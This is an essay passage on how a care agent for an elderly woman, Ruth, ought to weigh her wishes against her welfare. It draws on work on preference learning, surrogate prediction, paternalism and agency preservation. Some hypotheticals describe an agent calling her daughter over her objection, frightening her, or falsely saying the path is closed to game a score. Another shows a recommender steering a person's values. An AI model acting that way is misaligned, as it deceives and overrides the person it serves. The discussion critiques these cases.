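Ruth may sometimes ask for an afternoon walk because a neighbour has offered to come along after lunch. An agent with no feature for company would treat those orders as mistakes and overrule them. Milli and colleagues tested robots with too few or too many features. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could leave the person worse off than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with surplus features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but it still ended up with the largest possible advantage over the robot that always obeyed.

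A small example from the paper shows how a missing feature can make an order impossible to follow. Three actions have two features each, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If *s* is the sum of the two weights, the actions score −*s*, 0 and *s*. The last action scores highest when *s* is positive, the first scores highest when *s* is negative, and all three tie when *s* is zero. No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot never follows an order for it.

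Ruth could easily give an order that no weights can explain. Suppose her agent scores outings by a weighted sum of exercise and fresh air. Staying in has little of both, the summit has a lot of both, and the bench halfway up falls exactly between them. If Ruth asks for a taxi to the bench, the agent cannot explain the request, because someone who likes exercise and fresh air should want the summit and someone who dislikes them should stay at home. Watching her for longer would not help, because the problem is the list of features. She may go to the bench because she used to sit there with her husband. If the agent adds a feature that only the bench has, a positive weight on it can make the bench the best choice. Surplus features therefore make an agent more obedient, since each one gives it another way to explain an order. The example also suggests a weakness in scoring by weighted sums,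 since people often like a moderate amount of everything.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to notice that its list of features is too short. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether it could have made sense of each one individually. If it often couldn't, it concludes that it is missing something and continues to obey. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. They simulated people as noisily rational, and accept that real people are not.

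### What Ruth would want if she knew more

A more ambitious version of the view is concerned with what a person would want after learning more and thinking for longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the goal for a superintelligent machine acting for all of humanity. He starts with an example about one man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

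Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, the fridge holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade because you expect he would want it if he could see into the fridge. The entry lists three ways to extrapolate what a person wants, which are to consider what they would want if they knew more facts, had considered more arguments, or had more self-knowledge and self-control.

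Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If rain had washed out the path, Ruth would agree to the flat route as soon as she heard, so the distance would be short. At medium distance, she might come to prefer the park after a year of physiotherapy and much argument. At long distance, an extrapolated Ruth might want something that today's Ruth could not understand. Yudkowsky also worries about "spread", where the extrapolation could come out several ways, and "muddle", where a person's wishes contradict each other. Ruth's wishes would be muddled if she would regret the walks after a fall but would regret giving them up just as much.

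With a friend, Yudkowsky would extrapolate the friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reason is that people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He does not extend this rule to a powerful genie. He thinks a genie would not have helped someone if it explained why their wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway because they insisted.

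Ruth's agent is much closer to the friend. It has no inherited urge to meddle, but a purpose that mentions only her health and her home could lead it to meddle anyway, and its extrapolations would also be unreliable. Another of Yudkowsky's rules, which helps her less, gives a distant extrapolated self more power to say "don't" than to say "do", because it takes less confidence to prevent a regrettable act than to require a particular one. This rule favours stopping Ruth if the act in question is her walk, but leaving her alone if it is the agent's interference, so it can't settle her case until someone decides which act the extrapolated Ruth is judging.

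Arbital describes extrapolated volition as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. Its advice on confused preferences is more modest. If someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, you could still help by letting them pick their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Giving a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to them would not count as helping them.

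### Telling a preference from a mistake

Ruth's dispenser shows that she hasn't taken her painkillers for a month. She might value a clear head more than pain relief, or she might want the relief and keep forgetting to take them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never settle a question like this.

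One way to describe a person is with a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and lapses. An observer sees only her actions, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same ones.

| What Ruth wants | How she acts on it | What the dispenser shows |
|---|---|---|
| A clear head more than relief | Sensibly | Untouched pills |
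| Relief more than a clear head | Forgets the pill | Untouched pills |
| Relief more than a clear head | Always picks the option she likes less | Untouched pills |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed routine | Untouched pills |

More observation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows how the person would act in every possible situation, and that observer still cannot choose between combinations of preferences and ways of making decisions that all predict exactly those acts.

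Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, makes things worse. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program in which Ruth wants nothing and merely behaves as she does need be hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account would be longer because it would also have to record where she makes mistakes and how bad they are. Simplicity doesn't even help distinguish her wants from their opposites, since it takes only a few more instructions to reverse every want and have her always aim for what she wants least.

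An agent that makes no assumptions about a person's planner therefore cannot rule out doing serious harm. Whatever it does, its conduct will be at least half as bad as the worst it could have done under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

In their example, a poker player named Alice calls a bet while holding a very strong hand. She may want Bob's money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he must have the better hand because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see which calculation she makes. Doing the same with a human brain would require knowing what its parts represent.

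Still, people judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these "normative assumptions" because nobody could derive them from observation alone, and they think a machine will need some too. They regard finding a minimal set as a research problem that isn't hopeless.

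### Assumptions that could help

The agent's obvious first step with the painkillers is to remind Ruth. If she then takes the pill, she had probably forgotten it, and if she doesn't, she probably meant to skip it. This test assumes that a reminder only corrects forgetting. But Ruth might take the pill just to stop the messages, and the agent would then mistake the effect of its own pressure for her preference.

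The agent can also ask Ruth. When she says that the pill makes her drowsy, it can assume that she means it and knows her own reasons. This assumption is good for most people on most subjects, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence against relying on it completely. People's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions. In one experiment by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. An agent that treats Ruth's explanations as strong evidence will sometimes be wrong, but it has no better source.

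Armstrong and Mindermann report that Evans and colleagues built programs that estimate a person's wants together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This improves on treating every error as random noise, which would lead a machine to conclude that a person who makes the same mistake every day likes the result. But a model must also specify how strong the bias is in this person, for this kind of choice. Experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers sway how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full model would have to explain the difference.

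*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the machine should represent something other than a list of preferences, because such a list mixes a person's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and leaves out their reasons. Economists have proposed ways to correct preferences, for example by excluding choices made under addiction or counting only what people would choose with full information. The paper replies that each correction brings in outside judgements, such as what counts as full information. The same objection applies to extrapolated volition, because someone has to decide which facts and arguments the imagined Ruth receives.

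Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent what a person cares about and why it matters to her. In one of their examples, an assistant works out that a user who asks about health means "vitality and joy", not the longest possible life. Ruth's agent needs to make the same distinction, since her mandate says "well enough". A thick model would still rest on an assumption about what can count as a value, but people could see and debate that assumption. They accept that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

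Someone must choose the assumptions, and that choice will favour some interpretations of Ruth's behaviour over others. A company that sells health monitors might reasonably assume that customers want relief from pain and often forget their pills. If Ruth left her pills untouched for a month, its agent would then conclude that she had forgotten them. Ruth could choose some of the assumptions herself. She might tell the agent, "If I haven't said otherwise, assume I left it on purpose." Her instruction could also be mistaken, but it would reflect her own view of herself rather than the company's view of her.

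Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if the robot that best serves a person's preferences would sometimes disobey her, it would also take control away from a person who is irrational enough. In their formalism, an agent overrides someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own choices serve those preferences badly, for example by manipulating her. By that definition, an agent also overrides her preferences if it fails to make her perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann say that the formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which Ruth would be defending if she told the agent to stop improving her.

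### How well others predict a patient's wishes

Medical researchers have tested how accurately one person can predict another's wishes, because doctors often ask a relative what an unconscious patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. In each study, researchers described situations such as a coma after a stroke, asked the patients which treatments they would want, and separately asked the surrogates to guess the answers. Across 151 situations and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not.

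Individual studies disagree on whether discussing a person's wishes beforehand helps others predict them accurately. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which collects results for cases of cognitive impairment, includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with an average gain of 29% in accuracy. But *I Wish I Knew*, an article on how well older couples know each other's end-of-life wishes, draws on later research and finds that such conversations may do little for accuracy.

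A simple rule can predict patients' treatment choices about as accurately as their relatives can. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, derived such a rule from surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the situations where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives acting as surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. They suspect that these situations were easier to predict than the ones they had to leave out. Because the rule used no information about individual patients, the relatives' personal knowledge seems to have added nothing to their accuracy.

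High accuracy can also be weak evidence that a surrogate knows what a patient wants. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) reports that surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time overall. On one choice, between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they agreed 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so anyone who answered "yes" for every patient would have beaten the surrogates. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.18 for this choice and slightly below zero in another scenario.

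Others have proposed using computers to predict what a patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and describes a formal 2014 proposal by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler for a statistical model that would predict a patient's choice from traits such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that a prediction based on other people's answers does not respect the patient as an individual. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model trained on material by or about the patient.

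Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they had not finished a detailed prototype as of April 2026. They are encouraged by a related system that other researchers built from the survey answers of 1,811 people in Switzerland. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes that system as the first proof of concept. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as the relatives'.

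Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects in principle to personalised patient preference predictors (P4s). If a patient's messages contain real evidence of their wishes, people can read the messages, which keep more context than a model's output. If they contain none, the model will still produce a plausible answer, based at best on what similar people want. When a family has no time to read twenty years of messages at a bedside, a program could search them and show the relevant passages without predicting what the patient would choose.

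General tests of language models support part of Marchegiani's worry. Researchers build a "digital twin" by giving a model information about a person and asking it to answer as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Twins built from it predicted answers on 17 tasks with 71.72% accuracy. People do not always answer consistently, and the twins were 87.67% as accurate as people's own earlier answers were at predicting their later ones.

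*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used the same dataset to find out where the accuracy comes from. Twins given a person's complete answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographic facts such as age and sex. The complete answers did help somewhat in predicting how people would differ from one another, but the twins still varied less than the people did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce people's scores on personality questionnaires, and the predictions mostly stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a model that always guesses the middle will have a low average error even though its guesses don't distinguish one person from another.

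These results may understate what newer models can do, because the main *Twin-2K-500* tests used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now far behind the strongest ones. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which models built from interviews matched people's answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But a predictor that relies on averages is least reliable for unusual people such as Ruth. Most women of 72 with an arthritic knee do not climb a hill every day in pain they rate 6 out of 10, and a prediction based on women like her could easily be that she would take the pill and walk on flat ground.

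Better prediction would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. All these tests measure how well a relative or a model can predict what someone would choose, and even perfect accuracy would not show which of those choices were mistakes. People's preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

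### The walk and the pill

Ruth's agent has a great advantage over the surrogates because it can ask her what she wants. It also has about as much evidence about the walk as behaviour can provide. She has climbed the hill for years, she can say what she gets from it, and she kept going after the agent showed her the fall figures. If she understood those figures, continuing is strong evidence that she thinks the hill is worth the risk. The agent should estimate that she wants the walk and let her take it.

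The mandate is also evidence of Ruth's preferences. She signed it because she wants to stay in her home, and her walks on the hill show how much risk of losing it she accepts in order to walk there. The agent can respect both preferences by looking for ways to protect her that don't take away anything she values. It might suggest a second handrail on the stairs or a brighter light in the hall.

The agent should ask her once whether she is skipping the pill on purpose. If she says it makes her drowsy, the agent should believe her and switch the reminders off. If she says she keeps forgetting, it should keep reminding her.

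The agent may correct small slips that Ruth can easily undo, like the taxi booked for the wrong day, as long as it tells her. When the matter is serious, or when she has heard the agent's case and still disagrees, it should do as she says. An agent with a perfect model of Ruth wouldn't need this limit, but hers does, because its list of what matters to her may have gaps and its assumptions about her mistakes came partly from other people.

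This limit is less secure than the one set by the view that the decision is Ruth's. If the agent came to believe, on good evidence, that her walks were a habit she would be glad to lose, the value-learning view would give it a reason to stop helping her up the hill. On the view that the decision is hers, the agent should tell her what it believes and then still book the taxi.

If a fall left her unconscious, the agent could no longer ask her. It should tell her doctors and her daughter what she has said about treatment, in her own words and with the dates. It should label any prediction it adds as a guess.

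## Promoting the person's good even against their wishes

Suppose Ruth's agent knew exactly what she wanted and could always tell her slips from her settled choices. On the value-learning view, it would have nothing left to learn. A hard paternalist would also have it consider whether what she wants is good for her, and sometimes stop her if it isn't. To defend this, the paternalist has to show that a capable, informed adult can be wrong about her own good, and that someone else may intervene when she is.

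### Being wrong about one's own good

If Ruth's good consists of whatever she most wants, nobody can do her good by thwarting her, and hard paternalism is ruled out. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, calls this idea the "agent-constitution of the good". It holds that autonomous people know what is best for them and that their own desires and goals make it best. His example is a woman with diabetes who decides not to take insulin. Most people would agree that doctors should not force it on her. If agent-constitution were true, taking the insulin would not even be in her interest.

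Kious rejects agent-constitution, arguing that autonomous people can be mistaken about their good even when it seems to depend only on their own aims. He thinks the view seems true because people typically overlook the constraints on a person's good in private decisions, which are the ones where paternalism comes up.

Ruth could make such a mistake by misjudging how likely a serious fall is to force her out of her home. As before, the hill is worth the risk unless a serious fall would be worse for her than losing 20 years of daily walks. Suppose she would find leaving her home as bad as losing 30 years of walks, and set aside the other harms of a fall. If half of serious falls forced her to leave, the average serious fall would be as bad for her as losing 15 years of walks, and she should keep climbing. If three-quarters did, it would be as bad as losing 22.5 years, and she should stop. Her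 values are the same in both cases, so if she believes one proportion and the other is true, she is wrong about her own good by her own standard.

The obvious remedy for that mistake is to tell Ruth the right figure. Kious himself accepts that interfering with autonomous decisions is typically wrong. Anyone who wants to do more than inform people needs a reason to think that informing them is not enough.

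### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that governments should ban cigarettes and trans fats, shrink restaurant portions, raise compulsory savings and limit personal debt. She says people value liberty because they believe each person is well suited to running their own life, but psychologists and behavioural economists have ample evidence that this is often untrue. She would grab the arm of a man about to drink antifreeze that he mistook for a sports drink, even if he had heard her warning and didn't believe it. She thinks many ordinary choices are like his, because people do themselves grave harm only through an error in thinking.

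Giving people the facts often doesn't correct the error. Conly says that for most of their lives, people "sort of know" what matters. A motorcyclist without a helmet can know that he is more likely to be hurt without vividly imagining life after the injury. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked despite health education and high prices, and she thought it a good bet that most of them wished they didn't. Ruth could be in the same state if she has never pictured herself in a care home.

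A soft paternalist might justify interfering with someone who has not taken in the danger by saying that the person's choice is not voluntary. Conly replies that no neutral test shows when a person counts as informed. She also sees little difference between pricing cigarettes out of reach and banning them. Governments require seat belts because the harm they prevent is grave and immediate, but she sees no reason why an equally grave cancer should count for less because it comes later. She concludes that the only test is whether an interference does more good than harm, and she counts the feelings of the people it restricts among the harms.

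Sarah Conly would correct people's methods but leave their goals alone. Denbow (2014), reviewing Conly's *Against Autonomy*, calls this paternalism "means-only" and draws four conditions from the book. A restriction should serve a long-term goal of the person, be likely to work, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be the most efficient way to get the result.

Suppose the agent wanted to ring Ruth's daughter and have her stop the walks. That would serve Ruth's goal of staying in her home, and it might work. But Ruth would lose her walks on the hill and probably some trust in both her daughter and the agent, and walking poles or a handrail on the stairs would protect the same goal with less harm to her. Calling the daughter fails the last condition and perhaps the third.

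Denbow mainly objects that Conly takes people's goals for granted. Conly defends portion limits partly by arguing that people want to look the way their culture admires, which ignores those who reject that standard. An agent could make the same mistake by assuming that Ruth, like most people her age, wants above all to avoid falling. Many people also distrust the judgement of the old, and Denbow points out that paternalism has usually fallen on people at the margins of society, whose judgement others already distrusted.

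Conly defends laws but does not want individuals to interfere with one another. She argues that because everyone reasons badly, no group has a claim to rule the rest, so an elected government should make the rules. This argument would not exclude an AI agent that reasoned better than people do. But the agent's restrictions would apply only to Ruth, and she would have no vote on them, whereas a cigarette ban applies to everyone and she can vote against the government that imposes it.

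Even an agent that is very good at spotting Ruth's mistakes would often be wrong when it stopped her. Suppose 10 of every 100 choices she makes are bad for her, and the agent judges each choice correctly 90% of the time. It would catch 9 of the bad choices but also misjudge 9 of the 90 good ones, so half of its interventions would be errors. That might be acceptable if each wrong intervention wasted an afternoon and each right one saved her life. It would not be worthwhile if a wrong intervention harmed her about as much as a right one helped her.

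### Choices that are hard to undo

Defenders of interference therefore usually limit it to certain kinds of decision. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely (2026), in *When Is It OK to Decide for Other People?*, lists four conditions that make him more comfortable with it: the decision is big, it is hard to reverse, people can't easily learn from experience, and one side knows far more than the other. Retirement saving meets the first three, since a person who has saved too little finds out at 65 and cannot start again. The choice between broccoli and cabbage meets none of the four, because anyone can try both.

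Even where all four conditions hold, Ariely wants "not a prison, a standard", such as a sensible default for pensions. Where none holds, he would leave people alone. This applies to Ruth skipping her painkiller, because the choice is small and reversible, and she has already learned that the pill makes her drowsy.

The hill is harder to classify. A serious fall would be a large and perhaps permanent harm, and Ruth learns very little about her risk by walking. If her yearly chance of a serious fall is 10%, she has a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one, and at 5% she has a 60% chance. Ten safe years would therefore favour the lower figure by odds of only 1.7 to 1, though they might feel to her like proof. But she learns from every walk how much the hill is worth to her. She and the agent each know something the other doesn't, and the agent can share the fall figures with her.

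Stopping her may be just as hard to reverse. If Ruth gave up the hill for a year at 72, she might never be fit enough to climb it again. An agent that applied Ariely's conditions to the risks she takes but not to its own interventions would interfere too often.

Another kind of condition is that the choice must fit the person. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* discusses a proposal by Brudney and Lantos, who distinguish agency, the capacity to choose for reasons, from authenticity. They hold that others ought to respect a refusal of life-sustaining treatment only when it fits the values the patient has lived by. If a woman who had managed her diabetes carefully for twenty years refused insulin after one bad week, doctors might have grounds under this test to resist her refusal. Ruth's walk would pass easily. An agent applying the test would need to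 be careful because people do sometimes change their values, and the first choice that expresses a new value will look out of character.

### Models trained for long-run well-being

Some AI researchers now want training itself to aim at a person's lasting good. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this teaches models to please people in the moment, because someone judging a single reply cannot see what it leads to. They want providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being instead. It would follow the example of mentors and therapists, whom people trust partly because they will say unwelcome things.

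Their definition of well-being is more favorable to Ruth than a health score would be. They define it as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over time, and they note that intense pain can contribute to it, as when an athlete strains for a personal record.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it over several weeks can keep the user from facing the truth. They describe three ways to train a model to avoid this, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the person tolerate uncertainty. The second trains another model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. The third compares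 whole conversations by their results, such as whether people later felt less regret, which requires following up with people over time.

Anderson and colleagues take the charge of paternalism seriously, and propose letting users choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the model pushed back, it would briefly explain why, referring to the user's own goals or to the evidence. The user could overrule it or switch modes at any time. Laukkonen and colleagues defend their own proposal similarly, contrasting "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals. They compare the system to a lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final decision to them.

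These replies turn most of the proposal into a view based on consent. If Ruth chose the coach, it could tell her that she might lose the house because of the hill, and she could tell it to drop the subject. Someone who thinks the decision is hers would not object to that exchange. By Dworkin's definition it is not paternalism, because she agreed to it. The only parts of the welfare-first view left are that the model would aim at her lasting good and speak up without being asked.

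Some paternalism could remain in the training. Anderson and colleagues admit that opt-in design does not remove all of it, since defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want someone to audit those design choices. The measure of success could also bias the coach. A woman who gave up the hill at 72 may never find out what she missed, whereas one who breaks her hip there knows what to regret. If follow-up surveys missed the first kind of regret more often than the second, a coach trained on them would learn to argue for caution. Even if Ruth overruled it every time, its advice would still have a bias that neither she nor the coach could detect.

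If a person lets an agent overrule her, its designer must also decide whether that permission still holds when she later objects. If Ruth chose the coach in January and told it to be quiet in March, Anderson and colleagues would have it obey her in March. A designer who let the January choice prevail would be relying on consent she no longer gives.

### Welfare as a number

Oralytics is a phone app that prompts people to brush their teeth. Its algorithm learns by trial and error, using a score that its designers chose with unusual care. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles each used the app and a toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the patient's usual brushing time.

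The same group had worked out the score beforehand, in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022). It is

$$R = Q - C$$

where *Q* is the number of seconds the person brushes, minus any seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. *C* is a charge for sending a prompt, and it is zero when the app stays silent. The researchers planned to charge 100 points for prompting a good brusher who had received prompts more than about half the time over the past week, and 100 points for prompting anyone who had received them more than about 80% of the time. If a good brusher who had lately received 60% of the possible prompts then brushed for two minutes, the algorithm would score 120 if it had stayed silent and only 20 if it had sent a prompt. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives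 a formula of the same form for the algorithm.

The designers justified the penalty for sending messages by its effect on brushing, because people who receive too many messages stop responding to them. They also wanted to avoid annoying anyone, but they didn't base the penalty on respect for people who want to be left alone. They compared different penalties in simulations and judged each one by how well the simulated people brushed. Having no penalty gave the worst results throughout, though the designers had built the simulated people to lose interest when overloaded. When they made this loss of interest mild, the best setting dropped the extra penalty for messaging good brushers, because more messages still produced more brushing. So this method would keep sending people messages that annoy them as long as the messages improved their brushing.

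During the trial, the algorithm predicted whether a prompt would help from the time of day, the person's recent brushing, how many prompts they had received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. It learned that a prompt helped in the evening when someone had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app, but not in the morning when someone had opened the app and was already brushing almost ideally. A check against simulated trials suggested that both findings were real and that another apparent finding was due to chance. Trella and colleagues left the effect on brushing to a separate analysis. A follow-up trial with 230 people, only some of whom receive the coaching, is due to finish in September 2027, according to the registry details in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

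Tooth-brushing is close to the best case for this approach, since few people have a considered reason not to brush and the worst the app can do is send an unwanted message. Ruth has a reason for skipping her pill, but explaining it would make no difference to an agent with a similar score. The agent would remind her less often once reminders stopped working and more often if they started working again.

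Tests of health assistants can leave out autonomy too. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) presents the criteria a Google team used for an assistant that answers questions about people's Fitbit data. The team breaks five principles (safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation) down into more than a dozen narrower criteria. None of the principles or criteria is autonomy, although the team's review of earlier work names the erosion of autonomy as a critical risk. The nearest is "empowerment", which the team defines as the system's ability to motivate users and enable them to take action.

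On those criteria, a reply that talked Ruth out of the hill could score well for motivation and clear next steps. A reply that gave her both fall figures and left the decision to her could lose marks on both, though it might gain some for being informative. The omission does less harm in a system that only answers questions than in Ruth's agent, which starts conversations and can ring her family.

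### How a sensible score confines Ruth

Suppose a designer turns Ruth's mandate into a score by giving the agent one point for each day she spends at home. If she has a serious fall, the points stop for the rest of the year. If falls are equally likely at any time of year, a fall loses the agent half a year's points on average. The 2% risk of a serious fall if she stays indoors is an assumption.

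| What Ruth does | Chance of a serious fall in the year | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Walks the hill | 10% | 347 |
| Gives up the hill | 5% | 356 |
| Stays indoors | 2% | 361 |

An agent that maximised these points would try to keep Ruth indoors. The designer meant "at home" as the opposite of "in a care home", but the score gives no points for her going out. If a year in her armchair left her too weak for the stairs, that loss would appear only in later years' scores.

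The designer could award points for each walk on the hill. Walking would score higher than staying indoors if each walk earned 0.05 of a point, but not if it earned 0.03. The threshold is about 0.04, so Ruth's freedom to leave the house would depend on the second decimal place of someone else's guess.

### Autonomy as a term or a limit

A designer who wanted to protect Ruth's choices could deduct a fixed number of points whenever the agent overrode one. Suppose the deduction is 10 points, and one call to her daughter would be enough either to end the hill walks or to keep Ruth indoors. The agent would not call to end the walks, because that gains only 9 points, but it would call to keep her indoors, a larger interference, because that gains nearly 15.

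A deduction that grew with the size of the interference would avoid this result, but it could still be outweighed. If Ruth's risk rose to 20% with the hill and 10% without it, ending the walks would gain 18 points. The agent could also avoid the deduction by frightening her until she no longer wanted to go out, since it would then have no choice to override. Conly's way of counting has a related gap. If autonomy matters only through the feelings of the person restricted, a lie that Ruth never discovers, such as a false report that the path is closed, counts as almost no harm.

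The alternative is to make autonomy a limit. The agent would look for the highest score only among actions that don't override Ruth's informed choices, however many extra days at home overriding them would add. This limit would rule out the call to her daughter but still allow forty reminders a day, so it has to cover pressure and deception as well. Anderson and colleagues suggest something similar for training, with separate targets for support, truthfulness and the user's agency, and firm bounds on failures such as manipulation.

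A limit would also stop the agent from interfering even slightly to prevent a disaster. If Ruth had diabetes and stopped taking insulin, a single call to her doctor against her wishes might save her life, and a hard paternalist would say that no sensible rule should forbid it. But an agent's welfare score is likely to be incomplete, and a limit still holds when the score is wrong. A deduction from the score is less reliable, because the designer might have set it badly too. For an agent that acts every day with nobody checking, the limit is safer, with any exceptions written out in advance.

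### The verdict on Ruth

A welfare-first agent should let Ruth walk for now. It has no good evidence that the hill is bad for her, since she is the best source on what the hill and the house are worth to her. It should fit the handrail, suggest the poles, and stop reminding her about the painkiller.

If the hill raised Ruth's yearly chance of a serious fall by 25 percentage points, walking it would become bad for her if a fall was worse than losing four years of walks. A fall that led to her losing the house very probably would be. On this view, the agent could then call her daughter over her objection, even if Ruth understood the danger and had accepted it, whereas an agent that follows her choices would refuse to make that call.

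## Protecting the person's power to choose

If Ruth's daughter stopped the walks, Ruth would be able to do less than before. If Ruth lost the house because of a fall, she would be able to do even less. On a fourth view, the agent should compare these losses and keep Ruth able to do as much as possible. It doesn't have to decide what is good for her or work out what she currently wants.

The argument for this view is that those other judgements are uncertain. The agent could not tell from a month of untouched pills what Ruth wanted, and at 77 she may want something she would never have guessed at 72. She can have it only if that option is still open. A designer who accepts this still has to specify what counts as being able to choose and how an agent could measure it.

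### Goals that are still open

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI system can give people what they intend and still harm them, because it can also change what they intend. Feeling in control does little to protect people from this, since a choice can feel like their own even when somebody else has steered them to it.

Mitelut and colleagues therefore define agency by what lies ahead of a person:

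$$F = f(g_1) + f(g_2) + \dots + f(g_n)$$

Each *g* is a goal the person could still pursue. Its score, *f(g)*, reflects how much the goal would add to their long-term well-being and how able they are to achieve it. Before acting, the agent should estimate how the action would change the sum of these scores, and consider that estimate separately from its task.

A plain sum would let a big gain in one goal make up for the loss of another, so the formula multiplies the score of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor. As written, the penalty has no effect when a goal disappears completely, because its score is then zero and multiplying zero leaves it zero. Say the hill and the garden are each worth 4 to Ruth, and a change would raise the garden to 10 and reduce the hill to zero. The total rises from 8 to 10 with or without the penalty. Subtracting the lost 4 a second time would bring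 the total down to 6, below the original 8, which is closer to the penalty's purpose.

Mitelut and colleagues also count only goals that promote well-being. So whoever judges whether a painful climb promotes Ruth's well-being decides whether that goal counts, and the view was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

Their simulations show how options could disappear without anyone forbidding them. A simulated person chose 10,000 times among four actions that were equally rewarding in the long run. An AI system that only watched rated the four as best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, because of chance differences in the results. In the next version, the value the person placed on each action drifted at random, and they still chose all four about equally often. Then the AI began to recommend whichever action it rated highest, and each recommendation slightly raised that action's value.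 The increase was only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but the person ended up choosing one action almost all the time.

The nudges had so much effect because they kept pushing in the same direction. Ten thousand random steps of one unit, up or down, typically leave a value about 100 units from where it started, since most cancel out. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 in one direction move it 50 units. An AI that knew only the person's starting values did less damage but still narrowed their choices. A fixed limit on how far the AI could shift any value kept the options open, though Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that this result is trivial.

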